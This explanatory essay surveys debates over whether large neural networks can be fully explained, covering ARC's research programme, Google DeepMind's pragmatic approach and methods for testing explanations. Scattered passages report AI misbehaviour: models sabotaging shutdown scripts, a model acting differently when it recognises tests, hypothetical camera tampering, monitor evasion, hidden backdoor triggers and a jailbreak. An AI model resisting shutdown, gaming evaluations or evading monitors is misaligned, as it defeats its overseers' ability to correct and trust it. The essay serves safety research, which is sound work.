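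A trained network is also an apparent coincidence, since a network with random weights would almost never predict text or play chess well. Christiano stated the argument most boldly in August 2026. He considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He describes computational experiments with surprising results, such as simulated billiard balls that gather on one side of the table, or a search method that works 99% of the time when he had expected 1%. In essentially every such case, he says, people eventually understood the result well enough for a mechanistic analysis to roughly match what they observed. Machine learning is the exception, because people can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem but cannot predict that rate by analysing the model. Christiano hypothesises that networks differ from other computations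 only in being far more complex.

This record could hardly contain a counterexample, because an unexplained result counts as one that nobody has explained *yet*. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, gives an example in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). His colleagues looked at many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a simple informal argument for them. They found none for the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture says that such grids exist for every size that is a multiple of four, and mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true. ARC had to believe that it was either false or had a simple explanation that everyone had missed, which Matolcsi called an awkward foundation for a plan to make AI safe.

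ARC has tried to make the principle precise enough to be refuted. Neyman's version concerns reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The circuits take strings of 3n bits, and the surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of these has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ), or around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10.

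The conjecture is that a fast checking program exists that accepts every circuit with the surprising property when given a suitable, reasonably short explanation, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it is given. If the figure were 100%, the program would never wrongly accept a circuit, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a complexity theory statement that ARC believes is false. With 99%, the program only has to detect some unusual structure that might produce the property. Many theoretical computer scientists still think the conjecture is false.

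Neyman says that a refutation might lead ARC to stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) similarly say that if the conjecture fails, circuits that nobody can make sense of may be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models. They also propose a version of the conjecture about untrained neural networks instead of circuits. In this version, the rare property is that no input from a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative. They show that very wide, deep networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU doesn't meet this condition because it is never negative, but subtracting about 0.4 from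 its output fixes this.

### From mathematics to trained networks

Mathematics supports ARC's inference less directly than Christiano suggests, because people found and understood the explanations he cites. These examples give at least as much reason to expect readable explanations as unreadable ones. They also come from problems small enough for people to study, so they are weak evidence about a network with a trillion weights.

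The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better precedent, because mathematicians can now rely on the result even though nobody can yet follow the reasons for it. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages.

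ARC has no equivalent of Lean, though. Lean has exact rules for what counts as a valid step, but nobody has written down such rules for the informal arguments, like the one about coin tosses, that would make up ARC's explanations. Matolcsi thinks that doing so would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and ARC had made the project a low priority by the time he wrote.

Trained networks also contain facts about the world, which nothing inside the network explains. Matolcsi's example is that GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in American history, so an explanation of the network can only treat this as a brute fact about the training text. But once researchers accept some brute facts, they need a reason not to accept others. They could also accept "The model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a pattern in the data, and their explanation would then miss the deception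 that ARC most wants to catch.

Christiano replied under Matolcsi's post in 2026 that ARC now has a clearer answer and expects to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. For instance, the rules of chess and the two players' programs determine how much less often a program wins after losing its queen, so explaining this needs no brute facts. ARC allows facts learned from data, but would prefer the simplest ones that account for the network's performance. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, but this preference should rule out "This model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

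This reply is good because it replaces a vague boundary with a preference that researchers could in principle measure. But ARC has not tested that preference, and plans to do so only once it can explain networks whose inputs are fully specified. Christiano says ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest of these networks to its own standard.

The little evidence from trained language models is mixed. Hilton and colleagues took small transformers with one to four layers and tried to estimate how often each would choose a particular word as its top prediction. They picked words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method based on the model's internals beat plain random sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws more heavily on inputs likely to produce the rare event and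 then corrects for the oversampling. Since the internal method used only the model's last layer, this was a weak test of what a full explanation could do. ARC has since beaten sampling on networks with random weights, which have little structure to find.

Hilton says nobody has shown that the matching sampling principle holds for realistic transformers. Christiano is confident that the explanations exist, but he thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

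## The case that complete explanation of large models is out of reach

ARC dropped the requirement that people can read an explanation, but it still wants the explanation to be complete. Other researchers doubt that anyone will get a complete explanation of a large model, whether or not people can read it. They point to the amount of detail in a large model and to how much existing methods leave out, though hardly any of them claim to have proved that a complete explanation is impossible.

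Hopes were higher as recently as 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that new breakthroughs had convinced him the field had a real chance of fully revealing a model's inner workings. He compared the goal to an extremely accurate MRI scan. By December of that year, one of the field's best-known teams had given up on it.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then measure their progress on it with a "proxy task", a test they can run on today's models. They try the simplest method first and move to a more elaborate one only if the simple one fails.

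One reason for the change was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 on, hoping they would give a readable version of any activation. But these autoencoders reproduce a layer's activations only approximately, and the errors make the model worse at predicting text. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best then available into a language model usually made it perform as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following a circuit through several layers requires inserting several of them.

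Nanda's team doubts that the errors are only noise that needs no explanation, because larger autoencoders find new concepts in what the smaller ones left over. The autoencoders also did worse than the team expected on practical tests. For example, the team predicted that classifiers built on readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model has any information about a person named in the prompt.

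Modern AI systems are harder still to explain because they work over many steps, make random choices along the way and call on outside tools, so the algorithm extends beyond one pass through the network. Networks trained to be readable from the start avoid some of the difficulty, but Nanda's team sees no sign that they will become cheap enough for the largest models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which describes such networks, calls the work "a very ambitious bet". Gao, who works on them, accepts that the method cannot scale to the largest models. He also reports that randomly chosen neurons in these networks are much harder to read than those in the circuits his team isolated.

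That last observation fits the view Nanda's team has reached, that a network has some legible structure, which shows the main causes of its behaviour, and a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also affect its performance. The team believes that interpretability's successes have come from the legible part, with little progress on the tail. It is willing to ignore the tail, or to settle for an upper limit on how much it can matter.

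This is a judgement from experience, and nobody has measured how long the tail is. Later work has also weakened the case for superposition, one of the obstacles the team listed. The 2026 studies by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap suggest that neurons mix unrelated concepts less than people had thought. But a network could still rely on thousands of weak rules of thumb even if every neuron had a plain meaning.

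The team's other reason was that partial knowledge had started to become useful. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers don't intend) unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the activations produced by two contrasting prompts, and subtracted this "steering vector" while the model ran. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector, and the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what else was happening in the model.

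Nanda's team mentions a possible flaw in such experiments. The vector might contain some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting the vector could itself have caused the 8%. The team does not think this happened, but ruling it out requires knowing what else the vector affects, which is a small-scale version of what full understanding was supposed to provide.

In another case the team did not need to look inside the model at all. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before acting, and saw that it was confused about which instruction came first. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. (Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's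 coding models occasionally resisted even then.)

The team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up. It has given up on complete reverse engineering but not on making advanced AI safe, and it says it cannot rule out that the ambitious goal would succeed with more time. The team wants results within about ten years, and especially values work that would be useful if very powerful AI arrives in two to five years. Robert Wiblin (2025), summarising an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision "probably dead" because the barriers are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI. Someone who expects a longer wait, or who expects AI systems to do most of the interpretability research, could accept all of the team's evidence and still pursue complete reverse engineering. One reader objected to the deadline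 itself, arguing that Newton and Darwin could never have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

### The problem of hidden structure

A more general argument appears in the discussion under Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, where a commenter asked what "fully understand" means and considered several possible answers.

Complete explanation might mean that a person can answer any question about the model without handing the question to another system. The commenter considers this unattainable because reality is very detailed and AI systems absorb more of that detail than a person can hold. This seems right. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years. An explanation could be much shorter than the weights, but not arbitrarily short, since a model that can give the birthplaces of a million people has to store them somehow, and a complete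 explanation has to include them. However, few people hold this goal. Christiano's 2021 proposal required only that a person be able to check any given step.

A more modest goal is for a person to be able to answer any *particular* question about the model, given plenty of time, by studying only the relevant parts. The commenter replies that a perfect answer still depends on all the other parts, because the person must show there is "no hidden structure anywhere in the AI that invalidates your answer".

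Engineers can often study one program in isolation, because the operating system stops other programs from changing its memory. A transformer's layers aren't separated in this way. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, and later layers read the total. Suppose someone explains a model's answer with a handful of neurons and leaves out 10,000 others, each of which has only a thousandth of the effect needed to change the answer. If those small effects have random signs, they typically add up to √10,000/1,000, or a tenth of what is needed. If they all have the same sign, they add up to ten times what is needed. Knowing that each omitted neuron has a weak effect is therefore not enough to justify leaving them all out, because their combined effect could still change the answer.

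*Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023) covers an earlier, cruder form of this problem, which is whether looking at random bits of a model is enough to audit it for deception. Charbel-Raphaël thought it clearly was not. Simple arithmetic supports his view, since an audit of 1,000 random components would miss the deception 99% of the time if it depended on one component among 100,000. As an alternative, he considered listing every type of feature in the model, but found that procedure very poorly specified.

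The point about hidden structure is the best part of the sceptics' case, but it shows only that something has to go through the whole network before anyone can be sure of an answer. One person doesn't have to do it all. Thousands of people or programs could each examine one part and record what it cannot do, and the answer could follow from their records. Mathematicians rely on a similar approach in the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which splits the problem into many cases that a program checks one by one. The argument is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants certainty from human reading alone, but a smaller one for ARC, which never planned to have a person do the checking.

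The commenter then considers a goal short of certainty. Someone who understands the mechanism might still give much more reliable answers than pragmatic methods allow, using good informal arguments instead of proof. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this but now thinks two features of real networks make it hard. One is self-repair, in which other components compensate when a researcher removes one. If a component adds 10 units in favour of an answer and later components restore 7 of them after its removal, the experiment shows a loss of only 3. The other is negative heads, which are parts of attention layers that push against the answer the model is about to give.

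These objections apply to present-day methods, especially ablation. Researchers could explain self-repair as a mechanism in its own right, and a researcher who reads a component's contribution directly would see all 10 units. This part of the argument could therefore weaken as methods improve, but the problem of hidden structure will remain. The commenter also asks why anyone would still call such a goal "ambitious", and accepts that the disagreement with Gao may make little difference to what either of them would do.

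A mathematician in the same discussion wondered whether there might be a good explanation for each small region of the data but none for the whole. Together, these regional explanations could still explain the model end to end if they covered all the stated inputs and specified which explanation to use for each. The risk is that the model might behave differently in gaps between regions that no one had examined.

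Sceptics also argue that as systems grow more complex, so do their faithful explanations, until nobody can use them. Christopher Potts replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that biologists are not discouraged by the complexity of living things, and that neural networks ought to be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers do have an advantage here, since they can repeat any run exactly and record every activation. But biologists cure diseases without a complete account of a single animal, so their example supports Nanda's programme better than Gao's.

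These arguments leave room for a weaker goal. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda proposes maximising the chances of catching a misaligned model rather than seeking near-certainty, with interpretability as one source of evidence among several. The value of interpretability then depends on whether it fails in different cases from the other methods. Two monitors that each miss one case in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same cases.

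Some commenters on Gao's post argue that this goal is too weak. Correcting a model with a monitor also rewards the model for evading the monitor, so the monitor gets worse with use. One commenter says that, in the worst case, an AI could encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing to monitor. These are good reasons to want a fuller understanding, but not evidence that it is achievable.

### Training systems to explain other systems

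*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 response to both Nanda and Gao, proposes that if no person can completely understand a large model, perhaps another AI system can. The essay calls ambitious interpretability "very indirect and potentially impossible". It proposes instead to train an AI assistant, using a great deal of data, on a task it can do well only by learning something important about a network's internals, such as predicting what will happen when someone changes them. The training also has to make the assistant pass on what it learns in a form that people can inspect. More computing power would then improve the explanations without more human labour.

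The essay's main example is the system built by Huang and colleagues. It reads the activations in one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. An encoder with a vocabulary of 32,768 concepts marks 16 of them as active on each token. The decoder, an adapted copy of the same model, receives only these concepts and learns to predict the text that comes next. Further training teaches it to answer questions about the original model. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pass on information useful for answering many different questions.

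When a request disguised as a story about a dream tricked the model into giving harmful instructions, the decoder identified what the model was about to do in half of the cases. All the other methods, including asking the model itself, stayed below 30%. On a more complicated trick, though, the decoder succeeded more than three times as often without the 16-concept limit that lets people inspect the system.

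The concepts can also be hard to interpret. In one example, the model had assumed a user was male, and the relevant concepts were mentions of the names "Jeff" and "Luis". More training data made the concepts more interpretable at first, but the improvement began to level off around 100 million tokens. Huang and colleagues hope that a different training objective or a better architecture will overcome this plateau.

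They also argue that an assistant that succeeds at such tasks must have learned something true about the model's internal structure. That is plausible, but what it learned may be much less than an explanation. In another experiment, they asked the model for a very large prime number and included the answer in the question as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked how it had found the number, the model tended to give a clever but made-up method, while the decoder tended to mention the shortcut. But the decoder was working from activations on the message that contained the hint, so it would have given the same reply if it had only detected the hint and inferred that the model would use it.

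The model's error of treating 9.11 as greater than 9.9 is a better example. When asked what the model was representing besides numbers, the decoder mentioned dates and times in about 30% of its replies, and concepts related to dates were among the most active more than 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. Their intervention shows that the dates matter, and the decoder's answer is useful because it agrees with that result.

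This approach gives up on any person ever having the whole explanation. People get answers, can look at the concepts behind them and can test some of them, but they cannot tell what the assistant has missed. According to the essay, the assistant's understanding would become complete only in the limit of very large models and datasets. ARC's plan would produce something equally unreadable, but ARC forbids its estimators to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. An assistant that learns from examples always makes that assumption, so it is least trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs, where people would most want its help.

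*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more broadly to researchers judging their work by its scores on practical tasks: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." That choice is too stark, because a decoder that leads researchers to the right experiment has contributed to understanding even if nobody understands the decoder.

### The cost of finding an explanation

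ARC needs a practical way to find its explanations, even though nobody has to read them. David Matolcsi left ARC because he came to think it would not succeed. He puts the chance that ARC's full plan will work at roughly zero, and says his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%.

One of Matolcsi's main worries is that a search for explanations might use its compute on discoveries the model never made. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. A search that prefers simple explanations would be rewarded for discovering gravity. Such discoveries could take far more compute than training the model did, and the search might run out of compute before it reached the parts where deception could hide. ARC could tell the search to explain only what the model knows, but Matolcsi suspects that "what the model knows" has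 no clear meaning for a neural network.

A commenter replied that ordinary training solves the same kind of problem. Nobody specifies which facts a network should memorise and which it should derive from something more general, yet training settles this well enough as the loss falls. Matolcsi agreed that this works for training, but said ARC's search must also reliably explain any scheming, even scheming that doesn't affect the model's performance, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect it.

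Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs to divide up the budget this way. It now wants a single explanation, roughly as long as the list of weights, of the structure that training has put into the network, rather than a separate explanation for each behaviour. The estimator would handle the endless unstructured details, covering more of them the longer it runs. Nobody would then have to decide in advance whether gravity or deception deserves more attention. This approach is simpler, but it depends on the conjecture that an explanation of that length can capture all the important structure, and Christiano accepts that the plan now looks more ambitious.

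Matolcsi also argues that an explanation of what an AI achieves would need shortcuts that appeal to goals, because the world is full of people and other systems pursuing them. People use such a shortcut when they explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job. But suppose an AI guards a diamond, and the security cameras show the diamond in its place. "The AI's goal is for the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very competent" explains the picture equally well whether the diamond is safe or the AI has tampered with the cameras. Matolcsi never learned how ARC would decide when such a shortcut was acceptable.

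Christiano concedes part of this. He says that an AI that builds another AI to do its work may be as unsure about the new system as people are about the first one, and that ARC's methods don't guarantee that all later systems will be safe. He is more confident about tools. If a model uses a calculator, the explanation can include the fact that the calculator is accurate, and ARC would learn such facts from data, as machine learning normally does. He admits that this brings back the problem of where to spend effort, since something has to determine which facts to learn. He proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss. That is a short list for a calculator but could be enormous for a model that searches the internet or talks to people.

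### Explaining a network while it trains

If a standard assumption in cryptography holds, no practical method can explain every possible network from its weights alone, even when a short explanation exists. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but researchers believe that ordinary computers cannot recover the primes from the product in any practical amount of time if the primes are large enough. A network could contain such a product and behave differently whenever its input included the two primes. Whoever chose the primes could explain this in a sentence, but someone who had only the weights could not find the trigger.

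ARC therefore wants to build the explanation while the network trains. Its matching sampling principle, the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can do at least as well as sampling, has a "train and explain" version. This version requires a second process that runs alongside training to find the explanation, revises it as the weights change, and uses about as much computing as the training does. The estimator must then be as accurate as before when it uses that explanation.

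Revising an explanation throughout training is attractive because it limits the total computation. If each revision takes c times as much computation as the training step it follows, the complete explanation takes c times as much as the training, however many steps there are. A search through a finished network has no such limit. Finding a secret trigger 100 bits long, for example, could mean trying about 10³⁰ possible values. If the network learned the trigger from its training examples, a process that ran alongside training would have had access to those examples.

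This only works if a small change to the weights needs only a small change to the explanation. Training might instead build up many fragments that do nothing noticeable until a late step connects them, and the process would then have to revise much of its explanation at once. Matolcsi adds that, in practice, an AI company might keep building on a model it first trained years earlier. ARC would then have missed the start of training and might have to ask for a new model trained from scratch. He also finds it daunting that the process has to start while the model is still learning to predict text. Its explanation of the model's success at prediction would have to be general enough to account later for behaviour the model does not yet show.

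In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano separates the bet that explanations exist from a riskier bet that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Working by hand, mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena and reliably explained them. Gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that trains neural networks, now finds far more complicated ones, and he hopes it could also find the explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search. He puts the chances at "less than 50-50".

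The history of mathematics supports him only up to a point. The Hadamard conjecture is simple to state, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it, even an informal one. Training a language model also has an obvious quantity to minimise, the error in predicting text, but ARC has not yet found an equivalent quantity for explanations.

Christiano's estimate of about 10% is for a more demanding goal than winning both bets. ARC would need automatic, efficient methods that work on models trained on real-world data and can answer questions that sampling can't, before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI reaches that level. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant probability of finding out within 6–12 months, between February and August 2027.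 He considers ambitious mechanistic interpretability quite similar to ARC's project but significantly less likely to succeed.

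## How to tell whether an explanation is complete

The three positions differ partly because their proponents use different tests. Gao and Christiano want an explanation that can replace the network, ARC wants one that predicts average behaviour with little computation, and Nanda's team asks whether partial knowledge helps with a task. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim to have fully explained a network means little unless we know which test the explanation passed.

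### Removing everything outside a circuit

Researchers most often test a proposed circuit by ablating the rest of the network. If the network still does the task nearly as well, the circuit is sufficient for it. Researchers often also ablate the circuit itself and check whether performance falls.

Passing this test shows where the computation happens but not how it works. Someone could find the right components, describe them wrongly and still pass, because the experiment doesn't use the description.

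A loose test can also make a poor circuit look good. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied circuits made of individual connections between components. Most researchers test such a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including those outside the circuit. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections.

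The result also depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model to choose between two capital cities, and selected 12 neurons with large effects on the answer. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also made almost no difference. Those activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relies on. The zeroing result alone could be mistaken for evidence that the neurons hold information about capitals.

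Even a careful experiment depends on the assumptions that the circuit includes every route the network uses to reach its answer, and that changing an activation does not activate a route that is normally unused. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state such assumptions whenever they make causal claims.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests the description as well as the components. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of articles published in 2022. It relies on an explanation implying which activations are interchangeable. If a component only checks whether a number is greater than 3, its activation for the number 5 should work just as well when the number is 8.

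The test has five steps:

1. Researchers write the explanation as a diagram. Each node is a quantity, such as whether a string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and corresponds to one part of the network.
2. They pick a reference input at random. Its correct answer will be used to score the network.
3. Working back from the output, they give each part in the diagram its activation from a different input, chosen at random from those that have the same value of that part's quantity.
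4. They give each part that the diagram leaves out its activation from an unrelated random input.
5. They make all these swaps at once, repeat the process for many reference inputs, and average the loss.

If the explanation is right, the loss should hardly change, even though the network never processes the reference input itself.

The main example was a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each, and is right on 99.99% of random test strings. According to the explanation, it checks that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and that, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. Two heads check the totals, and another checks the running count. When the reference is "(())", the heads that check the totals can therefore receive their activations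 from "())(", which also has two of each.

The researchers scored each explanation by the share of the loss it recovered:

share recovered = 1 − (loss after the swaps − normal loss) / loss with shuffled outputs.

The normal loss was 0.0003, and shuffling the network's outputs among the strings raised it to 4.30.

| Explanation tested | Loss | Share recovered | Strings classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
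| Two heads check the totals and one checks the running count | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with details of how the two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As the 93% version, with details of how the running count works | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Scores fell as the explanation became more detailed, because each new claim allowed more swaps and therefore exposed more mistakes.

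These percentages overstate how good the explanations are. About 26% of the test strings are balanced, and a program that ignored the input and gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.573, or 87% on the same scale. The most detailed explanation scores lower than that. Percentages on this scale run high because the network is very confident, and confident wrong answers add a lot to the loss. The explanation does capture part of what the network does, since the network still classifies 82% of strings correctly after the swaps, while calling every string unbalanced would be right 74% of the time. One of the method's developers later said he was confused about what the percentages meant. Results like these helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability.

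A vague explanation can pass this test easily. The claim that the network's output depends on whether the string is balanced scores 100%, because it only allows swaps between outputs with the same correct answer. An explanation can also score well if it names a quantity that usually agrees with the right one. The version that scored 88% left out the check on the first parenthesis, and the omission could not be detected from the score. The test's developers suggested letting an opponent try to lower an explanation's score by adding details to it. If the score falls, the explanation has missed something that matters.

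### Axioms for matching each step

Causal scrubbing never runs the explanation as a program. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, propose running it alongside the network and comparing the two at every step. They divide the network into steps, usually its layers, and require the explanation to have the same number. One set of functions translates the network's activations into the explanation's symbols, and another translates the symbols back. Four axioms must then hold on all but a small fraction of inputs:

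1. Prefix equivalence: running the explanation from the start up to any step gives the same symbols as translating the network's activations at that point.
2. Component equivalence: any single step of the explanation gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's own translated activations.
3. Prefix replaceability: the network gives the same final answer when the explanation replaces all its steps up to any point.
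4. Component replaceability: the network gives the same final answer when the explanation replaces any single step.

Component replaceability is close to Christiano's replacement standard. The two prefix axioms also catch errors that build up across steps, since ten steps each wrong on 1% of inputs could together be wrong on 10%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the best-known account of a complete small network, a transformer that learned modular addition, came with evidence for the component axioms but not the prefix axioms.

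Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and up to five variables. They found that the first layer collects the two halves of each clause in one place, and the second tests combinations of true and false values. Five variables have only 32 combinations, so a small network can do this. The attention patterns were enough to explain the first layer, but for the second the researchers had to fit decision trees automatically. The axioms do not require the result to be readable, a property the researchers consider too subjective to formalise.

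A wrong explanation could satisfy the axioms if the steps are too large. If the whole network counts as one step, the axioms only require the explanation to give the right answers. Researchers also check the axioms on only a sample of inputs, so they can miss rare failures.

A more serious problem is that the translation itself can perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied causal abstraction, a related approach that also matches a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They also tested language models with random, untrained weights on indirect object identification, where a model has to complete "When John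 and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The untrained models could not do the task, but their match to an algorithm for it was still 100%.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which read a variable off along fixed directions in the activations. This assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although there are examples in smaller networks. The restriction is therefore reasonable for now, but an explanation that passes under it is reliable only if the assumption holds.

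### Squared error for a given amount of computation

In practice, ARC measures the squared error of a mechanistic estimate and asks whether sampling would do better with the same amount of computation. Its tests do not compare any steps.

The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, so estimating its accuracy from n random runs gives an average squared error of about 0.045/n. A mechanistic estimate that is off by one percentage point has a squared error of 0.0001, about the same as sampling 450 runs, so it beats sampling only if it takes less computation than those runs. A crude mechanistic estimate that ignores the weights would be 10%, because the network chooses among ten positions. That estimate has a squared error of 0.73, far worse than the average of 0.045 from a single run.

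If an estimate beats sampling, the method behind it has used the network's structure well enough to save some testing. But a single estimate can be close by luck. For example, guessing 95% for every network would be extremely accurate on this one. ARC therefore wants the error averaged over networks trained from different random starting points. Another method, which takes less compute, is to add enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly and check that the estimate changes with it.

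Averaging makes lucky guesses less likely to succeed, but mistakes within an explanation can still cancel out. An explanation might predict too many failures on long inputs and too few on short ones, and still get the total right. This test is useful for people who want to know the total, but it is weak evidence that anyone understands the individual steps.

### Surprise accounting

ARC uses a stricter test to decide whether it has fully understood a network. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in 2024, measures how surprising the network's behaviour remains once someone has the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total has two parts:

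total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts everything that had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to work. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if everything the explanation doesn't cover were left to chance. These correspond to the length and tightness of a compact proof, but both are measured in bits, so researchers can add them.

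ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

Someone might then notice that the last gate is an OR gate. Specifying this takes one bit, because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits, and the total falls to 107.25 bits.

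The circuit has two halves with the same shape, and the NOT gates follow a pattern across them. Checking the pattern takes another 15 bits. The pattern makes the halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to about 78%. The total is now 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits, which is hardly any improvement.

The last clue is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Describing this takes seven more bits, one for each pair of gates. Together, the patterns show that the two halves always compute opposite values, so one of them is always true and the OR gate that combines them always outputs TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

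ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC built the example by choosing one half at random, making the other half its opposite, and joining them with an OR gate. This fixed the same 23 choices, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a trained network, the total size of the weights sets an upper limit on the bits of optimisation. A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each can have received at most 32,000 bits, though the true figure may be much lower.

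A lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

The count depends on what the researcher initially treats as random. The OR gate adds one bit only because ARC assumed that every gate was equally likely to be AND or OR, and there is no agreed way to make this choice for a trained network. Overlooking some of an explanation's lucky coincidences also makes the total too low. The amount of optimisation is also hard to measure, so the test is much easier to apply to a designed circuit than to a trained network.

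### Several explanations for one network

Even a strict test may accept more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

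They first looked for circuits that compute XOR correctly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate whose output matched the neuron's activations. The circuits had 45,543 valid descriptions in total, an average of 535.8 each.

Starting from the algorithm gave a similar result. XOR can be built from simple gates in 56 ways within the allowed depth. Two of these were tested by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the network responded as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a combined total of 159 different places in the network.

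As hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions explaining a network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell as networks had to compute more functions at once, but only up to about four. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

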